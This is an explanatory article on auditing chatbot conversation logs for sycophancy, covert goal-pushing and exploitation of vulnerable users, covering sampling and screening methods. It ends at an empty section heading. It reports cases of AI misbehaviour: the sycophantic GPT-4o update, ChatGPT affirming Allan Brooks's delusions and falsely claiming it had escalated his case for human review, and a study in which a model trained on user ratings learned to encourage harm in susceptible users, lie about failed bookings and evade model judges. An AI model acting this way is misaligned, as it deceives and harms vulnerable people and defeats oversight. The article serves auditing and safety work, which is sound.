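# Auditing chatbot conversation logs for sycophancy, hidden aims and exploitation of vulnerable users

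## What is a log audit, and what does it look for?

A log audit is a planned review of a sample of people's conversations with a chatbot, done to measure how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use. The companies that run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude keep records of these conversations. An audit looks for signs that the chatbot flatters people, steers them towards somebody else's aims, or takes advantage of those in distress. A reader may see nothing wrong in a single reply but may notice these patterns across a few thousand.

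### What the logs contain and who holds them

A conversation log is the stored text of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, with times and the model version. This text can be hard to search. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it compresses ChatGPT logs before putting them into long-term storage, after which only a little information about each conversation, such as its date, remains searchable. To find every conversation that mentions a particular newspaper, the company would have to decompress billions of them.

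The filing comes from a copyright suit by the New York Times and other publishers. The two sides dealt with the problem as an auditor would, by agreeing on a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and accepted 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample, partly on privacy grounds, but a district judge ruled against it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

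The company that runs the chatbot has the fullest record. OpenAI, for example, keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It then schedules the chat for erasure within 30 days, unless it has already detached the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Businesses that build services on a company's model may also hold records. Anthropic advises those using Claude to store an identifier with each request and to consider giving each user one. Users have their own chat histories, and some donate them to researchers.

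A log of whole conversations reveals more than a log of single prompts and answers, which makes it more useful to an auditor. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reported that OpenAI raised this difference as a privacy concern in the copyright dispute, comparing access to whole conversations to eavesdropping on a full conversation instead of a five-second fragment.

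### Tests before release, live moderation and audits

Before a company releases a model, it tests the model on invented prompts. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a public test of this kind, *DarkBench*, and ran it on 14 models. It has 660 prompts designed to draw out manipulative replies. Other tests imitate longer conversations. In SpiralBench, described in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one language model plays a user for 20 turns and another grades every reply on nine criteria, including sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions.

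A developer can repeat such tests on each new model before release, but they don't show how often real users meet the behaviour. Kran and colleagues found manipulative patterns in 48% of their test conversations, but they had written the prompts to provoke such patterns. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that error rates on its own deliberately hard tests do not represent average traffic. Outside testers also cannot systematically test a product's private system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, whereas logs record the replies that users received under those instructions.

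Live moderation works on real conversations while they are in progress. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are versions of Claude instructed or trained to detect particular violations of the company's rules. When one detects a likely violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. It can also warn the user or close the account. The simplest form of moderation checks one message at a time and may block it or issue a warning, but OpenAI has begun to give ChatGPT context from earlier messages, so far for risks of self-harm and harm to others.

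An audit takes place after the conversation, when no user is waiting for a reply, so the reviewer can read the whole exchange, compare it with others and estimate how often something happens. Anthropic uses live classifiers and separately monitors traffic across many accounts to learn how common particular harms are. There is still little independent research of this sort. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), itself an audit of a deployed agent's transcripts, notes that few studies have measured what such an agent does turn by turn and connected it to how users fare.

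### Sycophancy, covert goal-pushing and exploitation

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose a man writes that he will resign tomorrow to sell candles, has one month's rent saved, and wants an opinion. A sycophantic chatbot replies that the decision is courageous and his talent guarantees success. A chatbot that is warm without being sycophantic compliments the candles, then asks how he will support himself once his savings run out. A friendly tone is harmless in itself, so an auditor who marks it down will be measuring politeness rather than sycophancy.

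Audits define sycophancy differently. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a log audit of conversations in which people asked what to do in their lives, assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. Kran and colleagues set a lower threshold, counting "even slight dishonesty" that reinforces what the user already believes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses a still broader definition that includes the reflective summary, in which a chatbot restates what the user has said, as attentive listeners often do. That code covered 36.3% of the chatbots' messages in the study, so a good part of any headline figure for sycophancy may result from the definition used.

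Covert goal-pushing means steering users towards an aim that is not theirs and has not been disclosed to them. Suppose a student asks a chatbot which budgeting app to use. The chatbot recommends a paid one and says that most students choose it, but doesn't mention a free rival or the commission that the chatbot's owner earns on each sale. The same recommendation would have been acceptable if the chatbot had disclosed both, because the student would have known to discount the advice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. In open persuasion, the person generally knows. The undisclosed aim could also be political, or could favour the chatbot's maker. DarkBench includes a pattern of the latter kind called "brand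 bias", as when a model from Meta ranks Meta's Llama above its competitors.

Exploiting vulnerable users means taking advantage of a person's distress, isolation, youth or impaired judgement in a way that harms them. For example, a widow writes that she talks to nobody but the chatbot and must cancel her subscription because money is short. The chatbot answers that no one else will ever understand her so well and that her leaving would hurt. A search for concealed influence alone would miss this case, because the chatbot pressures her openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) uses guilt trips to show why covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation.

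Helping a distressed person can look like exploiting one, since both involve long, emotional conversations. They differ in how the chatbot responds to the distress. OpenAI has published an example of the kind of reply it trains for when a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The chatbot thanks the user for the kind words, then explains that it is there to add to what other people give, not to replace them.

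Sycophancy is the only one of the three behaviours that an auditor can mostly judge from the text, even when the text gives only one side of a story. For example, Anthropic considers it sycophantic for Claude to agree, based only on a user's account, that the user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. An auditor can see from the log that Claude didn't have enough evidence to say this, without knowing whether it was true.

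Covert goal-pushing and exploitation also involve a motive or a beneficiary, which the log may not reveal. The reply about the budgeting app would read the same if there were no commission and the model had merely picked up the app's popularity from its training text. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may learn to manipulate without any designer wanting it to, by imitating manipulative human writing or because manipulation earns approval and clicks. They distinguish an incentive, which exists when a behaviour raises the system's reward in training, from intent, which requires that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. A conversation log doesn't include the training set-up or a view into the model's workings, at least one of which an investigator would want in order to establish incentive or intent.

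One way around the difficulty is to avoid asking whether the chatbot has a mind. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several possible bases for attributing an intention to a chatbot, including its designers, the product and the user, and adds that one could instead go by the foreseeable effect, as negligence law does. Foreseeable effect suits a log audit best, because the auditor can at least observe what the chatbot did repeatedly and to whom. Finding out who profited still requires contracts, system prompts or training records.

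### What an auditor counts

In a log audit, a reader labels messages or conversations using a rubric, which is a written set of criteria. A model judge is a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human reader, and it makes errors of its own. Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users that show a behaviour. Recall is the share of true cases that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true.

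Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are sycophantic and that the judge flags 120, 80 of them correctly. Recall is then 80% and precision about 67%. An auditor who estimated prevalence by counting flags would report 1.2%, when the true figure is 1%. OpenAI notes that there is a trade-off between recall and precision, so it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases.

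The auditor must also decide whether to count messages, conversations or users. A few very talkative users can dominate a count of messages. Counting conversations keeps replies in context. Counting users shows how many people a behaviour affects, and the result can differ a good deal from a message count. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. With 800 million weekly users, even 0.07% is 560,000 people.

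The largest unit a log audit can examine is the whole population of users. If a chatbot leans slightly in one direction in every answer, the effect on any one person may be unremarkable. The lean then shows up only in totals across all users, or when those totals are compared before and after a change to the model. An update to a popular chatbot can shift those totals overnight.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

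In the spring of 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published later that week on 2 May, gave a fuller explanation. Part of a model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes reward agreement. The company's early assessment was that the new signal, together with changes to memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial individually.

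The update passed through several checks on its way to the public:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of those used to clear a release tracked sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
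- Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model reported that it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI sided with the A/B test and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the winning version, known inside the company as HH, did well partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the discussion never reached the formal review. In either case, people inside the company had noticed a problem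 that it had no way to measure, and the measurements it did have favored HH.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained in public. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts one of the more serious cases, in which ChatGPT expressed pride in a user who reported having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

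OpenAI went back to a release from late March, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but that version also had problems. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Since March, he had been getting odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in conversations. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5, which became the default in August, had reduced sycophancy. As of Georgetown Law's July review, no one outside OpenAI had confirmed the fixes it promised in the spring.

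The A/B test had produced conversations as well as ratings. None of these accounts mentions anyone checking a sample of those conversations against a rubric for sycophancy, and OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem. Such a check would have measured the flattery itself rather than, as the ratings did, only how much people enjoyed it. If OpenAI had also compared logs from before and after the March update, it might have learned that the version it was about to restore was also sycophantic, though less so.

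## What can a record over time show that a single reply cannot?

Some of the flattery in the April 2025 update was obvious from a single reply, such as the one about the soggy cereal cafe. Other faults appear only when an auditor compares many replies. A chatbot may get worse as a conversation goes on, or harm the same person in small amounts over many conversations. It may also treat a few users badly while serving the rest well, or give everyone answers with the same slight bias. An auditor needs a different kind of record to detect each of these patterns.

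### Escalation within a long conversation

A language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, so its earlier replies influence the next one. If it has already agreed that a user's theory is important, further agreement fits the text better than sudden disagreement. The user changes too. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's cognitive biases reinforce each other, strengthening unhealthy beliefs in vulnerable users and increasing their isolation. Their simulations show that such a loop could work, but not how often it happens.

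Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* describes cases in which a user brings up a grandiose or paranoid idea and the chatbot affirms it, without the pushback a friend or therapist would normally give. Suppose a man writes that he has noticed a pattern in the prime numbers. The chatbot reasonably calls this an interesting observation. Forty messages later it calls the pattern a breakthrough, and by the hundredth message it is helping him write to a government agency. A reviewer who read only the first reply would pass it, and one who read only the last would see that something had gone wrong but would need the earlier messages to see how.

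An auditor needs to score each reply in order across the whole conversation to see escalation, because an average can hide when the chatbot's behavior changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, when tested in ChatGPT, referred a simulated user to outside help at similar overall rates. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth of 20 turns and then became less frequent. GPT-5's started low and peaked near the end, when a user who is still caught up in a delusion probably needs the help more.

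The order of the messages also shows whether the chatbot introduced an idea or agreed with one the user had raised. An auditor has to check this to judge how much the chatbot contributed.

### The Brooks transcripts

The best-documented case of escalation took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Brooks stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

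Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcripts with Brooks's permission. They are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam.

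Adler read the transcripts and also ran automated classifiers on them. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI had developed these classifiers and published them earlier in 2025 as part of its research with MIT. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness.

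These figures show that the flattery was persistent but not whether it escalated, because a single percentage for the whole record would be the same whether the agreement grew or was constant from the first day. Landymore also doesn't report how many messages Adler scored, how he selected them, or how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations. The last omission matters most, because 85% would be much less striking if the classifiers found unwavering agreement in half of ordinary conversations than if they found it in one in twenty. OpenAI was in a position to make this comparison. Phang, Lampe and colleagues report that its research with MIT had included an automated analysis of over 4 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues.

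Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their output was not connected to the rest of its safety work. Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, partly by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

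When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks doubted this and asked again. ChatGPT claimed that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

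ChatGPT could not request a human review or check whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found ChatGPT's claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added a way for ChatGPT to request a review.

A reviewer who saw only the first of these replies might have marked it as good conduct, since the chatbot seemed to take a distressed man seriously and pass his complaint to people who could help. Even with the complete transcript, a reviewer couldn't tell that the chatbot's claim was false. An auditor would have to compare the claim with a list of what the product can do, or with a record of the flags OpenAI's systems had raised.

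Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff and offered them the full transcripts. They replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and, after he protested, a general message about chatbot errors. OpenAI already held the record that Adler later analysed, but Adler found no sign that anyone who could act on the complaint had read it.

### Harm spread over separate conversations

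A check that reads one conversation at a time ignores earlier chats, even though the user remembers them and a chatbot with a memory feature can draw on them. Suppose a woman asks on Monday whether her sister was rude, and the chatbot agrees. On Thursday it supports her decision to skip a family dinner. The next week, it helps her write a message telling her parents not to call. Each answer may be defensible given what she wrote that day, but over ten days the chatbot has helped her cut off her family without asking for their side of the story.

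Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* compares this pattern to a slow computer intrusion, in which the attacker avoids detection by keeping every action small. Its clearest example comes from social media. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from self-harm in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about depression and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. In 2022, a coroner found that this material had contributed to her death and that the platforms' algorithms had pushed harmful content she had not requested. The comparison is loose because a chatbot writes its replies instead of selecting posts, but in both cases a reviewer who judges one item at a time will underestimate the total harm.

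A user's early conversations may contain nothing wrong. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues examined news reports of 17 people who had developed psychosis in connection with chatbots. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that some of them began with ordinary practical use and later developed a consuming fixation. News reports favour dramatic cases, so these can't show how common this path is, but they are a reason to check what came before the first alarming conversation.

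To study a record over time, the auditor needs an identifier that links a person's conversations, along with their dates and whether the chatbot's memory was on. Linking them intrudes on the person's privacy, because a year of someone's chats reveals far more than any one of them. The record will also have gaps, because people delete chats and some use more than one company's chatbot, as Brooks did.

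OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, for example to recognise that an innocent-looking request follows an earlier threat. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long.

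OpenAI announced the summaries in May 2026 together with new training that helps ChatGPT notice risk building up within a single conversation. It reported these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Where the risk emerged | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

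These results come from internal tests on difficult conversations that OpenAI constructed to imitate high-risk situations, not from ordinary use. OpenAI also doesn't report the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise in safe responses from 40% to 60%, or from 10% to 15%. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

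Safety summaries would probably not have helped Brooks, because they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and he believed he was saving the world. They are also designed to record signs of danger from the user. A log audit would have to record what the chatbot did as well, such as how many times it told him he was a genius.

### Good treatment for most users and bad treatment for a few

Training a chatbot on users' approval can lead it to treat people differently. Most users may approve of sound advice, while a few give higher ratings to replies that encourage something harmful. If a conversation contains clues about which kind of user is writing, the model gets the most approval by giving each kind the replies they rate highly.

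*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that produced this behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. The simulated users talked about personal problems as if to a therapist, tried to book tickets, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations.

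At first, bad behaviour could win over every simulated user. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage violence and drug abuse in the therapy conversations and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by limiting this weakness to a minority of users. These users had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful encouragement. The others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate answers. It still did this when the backgrounds no longer described the susceptible users as gullible, so it could evidently use other clues.

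Standard tests did not detect this. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original on two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the scores of harmful models but did little to stop their harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

A simple average from real logs could miss a chatbot that behaves badly mainly with susceptible users. Suppose it encourages harmful plans in 80% of conversations with susceptible users and 1% of conversations with others. If susceptible users account for 2% of conversations, the overall rate is only about 2.6%, which an auditor might reasonably mistake for occasional errors spread evenly across users. To find the split, the auditor needs some information about users, or enough of each person's history to infer it, and must then compare replies to similar requests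 from different people. Williams and colleagues illustrated the difference with two openings that varied only in how they described the user's character.

A language model acting as a judge can miss harm even when it is shown the right conversations. In the experiment, such judges could identify open encouragement of harmful behaviour but often missed subtler steering. When the researchers used them to filter the training data for the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings. It learned instead to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

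The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to target some users, but not that any deployed chatbot does so. The users were simulated, the exchanges lasted one or two turns, and the main model was small even for 2024. However, harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that the users need not be typical, because the model can learn to target even very rare users.

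The GPT-4o update, which came about five months after the paper, supports the claim that user feedback can make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic. It is weak evidence for targeting, because the updated model flattered users in general.

### A small lean in every answer

A change to the training data, the reward signals or the system prompt can shift all of a chatbot's answers slightly, yet each answer may still be one that a fair adviser could have given. Help Net Security reports, without naming the study, that deployed language models affirm users about 50% more often than humans do. If people would side with the writer in 40 out of 100 personal disputes, a chatbot at that rate would do so in 60. At least 20 of those answers would be too generous, but a reader may not be able to tell which, because any one of the 60 might be defensible.

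To measure such a lean, the auditor needs many comparable requests from across the user population, and a smaller lean requires more of them. The auditor also needs a baseline, such as answers to the same questions from people, another company's chatbot, or an earlier version of the model.

Logs record which model wrote each reply, which makes versions easy to compare, but the users may have changed at the same time as the model. If an update arrives just before the school holidays, a rise in flattery might come from students asking for less help with homework and more with their friendships. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing similar requests. An A/B test that assigns users at random is better still, because both versions then serve similar people during the same weeks.

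### Why a test of the same model may mislead

Invented conversations may not fully replace people's logs for finding these patterns, partly because testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets software send it prompts directly, while most people use an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two channels for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers tried 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, with both models through both channels, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. For the ChatGPT tests, research assistants copied its messages into the chat window by hand.

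Two assistants then graded every reply for four undesirable behaviours, including sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions, and four desirable ones, such as pushing back. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred the user to outside help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved worse in ChatGPT than through the API, though the gap was smaller. A tester therefore couldn't correct API results by applying the same adjustment to both models.

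OpenAI's documentation describes the API versions as a way to evaluate the models people use in ChatGPT. The company may add instructions or filters to ChatGPT, but the study could not establish why the API and ChatGPT results differed. The API results also changed over time under the same model name. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much undesirable as desirable behaviour on these openings, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

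The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and channel. The simulated user was not modelled on real conversations, and each conversation lasted 20 turns, much shorter than Brooks's 300 hours. The researchers also used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next, so they could not observe any effect of memory. Their results are good evidence that API tests can give a wrong picture of how the product behaves, but they do not show how far tests through either channel differ from real use.

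### Patterns that are only chance

A long record gives an auditor more chances to find a meaningless pattern. Suppose an auditor checks a conversation for trends in 20 behaviours, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Hindsight adds to the problem, because an auditor who knows that a conversation ended in a breakdown will find warning signs in replies that would otherwise have seemed harmless.

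One instance is enough to establish some findings, such as that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have reported Brooks's conversation. But to test whether a chatbot became more flattering over three weeks, the auditor should write the rubric and define the expected trend before reading the log, then score the whole log or a random part of it. Almost any record of a million words would look alarming if the auditor chose only the most alarming passages.

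An auditor can test whether flattery rises over a conversation by shuffling the scored replies many times. If the flattery grew, scores should rise more steeply in the true order than in nearly all of the shuffled ones. Neighbouring replies tend to resemble each other, so this test can overstate the certainty of a trend in a single conversation. A similar rise across many conversations is better evidence, especially if the auditor finds it in one set of logs and confirms it in another.

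The auditor also needs long conversations that ended well, for comparison. Adler studied Brooks because something had gone wrong, and Morrin's 17 cases came from news stories about psychosis. A chatbot might grow just as enthusiastic while helping someone with a novel for three weeks. If so, rising praise would be a poor warning sign of harm on its own, though the praise could still be sycophantic.

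The scores depend partly on who does the grading. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.52 when the researchers combined the behaviours into desirable and undesirable totals. The main results were the same whichever grader they used, but a small rise in a score at one turn of a conversation could easily reflect the person grading it.

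*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a model judge that looks for signs of a one-sided emotional bond between a user and a chatbot. The judge scores every message several times in independent passes, so a single odd verdict carries less weight. In each pass it reads only the conversation up to that point, so later messages can't influence the score. All the passes use the same model, however, so repetition won't remove a bias that affects every pass.

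## How are conversations chosen for review?

Judging every conversation in full would cost too much, so an auditor works from a sample. How the auditor draws the sample determines whom the results describe. A sample of complaints, for example, describes people who complain. The auditor must also choose a sampling frame, the list of conversations from which the sample is drawn. If the frame leaves out deleted chats, the sample can't include them, however it is drawn.

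### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every eligible conversation has the same chance of selection, regardless of how suspicious it looks. The rate of a behaviour in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of its rate across all eligible conversations. But the estimate is imprecise for rare behaviour unless the sample is very large.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, measured disempowerment potential, which it defines as a conversation's risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of Claude.ai conversations, which is a realistic rate to work with. Severe cases include a chatbot confirming a delusion or presenting fabricated information.

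At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about 8 cases. The Wilson method gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. For a sample of n conversations, of which a share p are cases, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 8 cases in 10,000, the interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.16%. A second audit of the same size would usually fail to distinguish a doubling of the rate from chance. The Wilson method also gives a sensible interval when the auditor finds no cases in 10,000. Its upper limit is then 0.04%, while the simpler textbook formula would give an interval of zero to zero.

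Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,499,397 conversations at random, enough to narrow the sampling-error interval around their estimate to about 0.072% to 0.080%. That interval doesn't account for mistakes in judging the conversations or for differences between the sampled week in mid-December 2025 and the rest of the year.

### Stratified samples

An auditor can use a limited budget better by dividing the sampling frame into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. Topic is an obvious way to define the strata. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. An auditor who drew a simple random sample would therefore spend much of the budget reviewing conversations about software development.

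The auditor must then weight each group by its real share of conversations. Suppose relationship conversations are 5% of the total and have a rate of 8%, while all others have a rate of 1%. The overall rate is 1.35%, but an auditor who sampled the two groups equally and did not weight them would report 4.5%.

Stratifying by length ensures that the sample includes enough very long conversations, such as those of Allan Brooks. Stratifying by language can reveal a problem that affects only speakers of a less common language, and stratifying by model version lets the auditor compare versions. However, each extra division leaves fewer conversations per group, and a classifier that assigns topics will put some conversations in the wrong group.

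### Screening before judging

To find very rare behaviour, an auditor can use a screening classifier, which takes little compute, to select conversations for full judgement. In an invented example, 760 of a million conversations are true cases. The screener flags 7.35% of the conversations and catches 90% of the cases. The auditor can make 10,000 full judgements and divides them equally between flagged and unflagged conversations.

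| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 73,500 | 926,500 |
| True cases | 684 | 76 |
| Full judgements | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of selection | 6.8% | 0.54% |
| Weight of each selected conversation | 14.7 | 185.3 |
| Cases the auditor can expect to find | 46.5 | 0.4 |

Each conversation's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection, so each flagged conversation in the sample represents 14.7 conversations and each unflagged one represents 185.3. If the auditor finds 47 cases among the flagged conversations and none among the unflagged ones, the estimate is 47 × 14.7, or about 691 cases in the million (0.069%). Finding one case among the unflagged conversations as well would raise the estimate to about 876 (0.088%).

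Over many repetitions, these estimates would average 0.076%, with a typical error of about 20% of the true rate. A simple random sample of 10,000 has a typical error of about 36%. A simple random sample would need more than 30,000 full judgements to match the screened design's precision.

The 76 cases that the screener missed cause over half of the remaining variance. The auditor could avoid that noise by judging only flagged conversations, which would cut the typical error to under 10%. But the estimates would then center on 0.068%, which is too low, and a larger sample would not correct this. Dividing by the screener's recall of 90% would, if the auditor knows the recall for the conversations under review.

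Pinterest uses a more gradual version of this design to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to be sampled. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring item some chance. For three kinds of violation, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times, compared with sampling by views alone.

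The same researchers tested the design on simulated data. Using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but making selection depend too strongly on the score produced a wider interval than ignoring it, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected received very large weights. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate remained almost unbiased. A poor screener therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it much, as long as every item can be selected and the auditor knows its chance of selection.

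### What Anthropic's screener left out

Sharma and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model, to screen conversations. It removed those with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. The researchers excluded the malicious ones because they reasoned that a chatbot should not empower someone to do harm. The screener passed 110,233 conversations to a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to judge in full.

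To test the screener, the researchers ran it and the larger model on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The screener kept almost 90% of the conversations in which the larger model found moderate or severe disempowerment potential, or a moderate or severe risk factor such as vulnerability. It removed 78% of the conversations overall.

This recall figure may not apply to ordinary use. The screener kept about 22% of the rated conversations but only 7% of the random sample, so the two sets evidently differed. The test also treats the larger model's labels as correct, so it can't reveal cases that both models missed.

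The published rates count everything the screener removed as harmless. If it missed 12% of severe cases in the random sample, the published rate would rise modestly, from 0.076% to about 0.086%. The researchers found that the screener missed a smaller share of the more serious cases than of the mild ones.

The kinds of conversation it removed may matter more than their number. A man who asks for help hurting his neighbours because he believes they are poisoning him shows malicious intent, but he may also have a delusion that the chatbot has encouraged for weeks. One user in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* came to believe they had to kill OpenAI employees. A screener with this rule might remove such a conversation, though an audit for exploitation of vulnerable users should include it.

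Technical conversations can also contain sycophancy, such as praise for insecure code. Covert goal-pushing could be even easier to miss, because a chatbot that favours its owner's cloud service would do so mostly in technical conversations. An auditor looking for either behaviour would need a different screener, and should judge a random sample of the conversations it removes for each reason.

### Complaints and ratings

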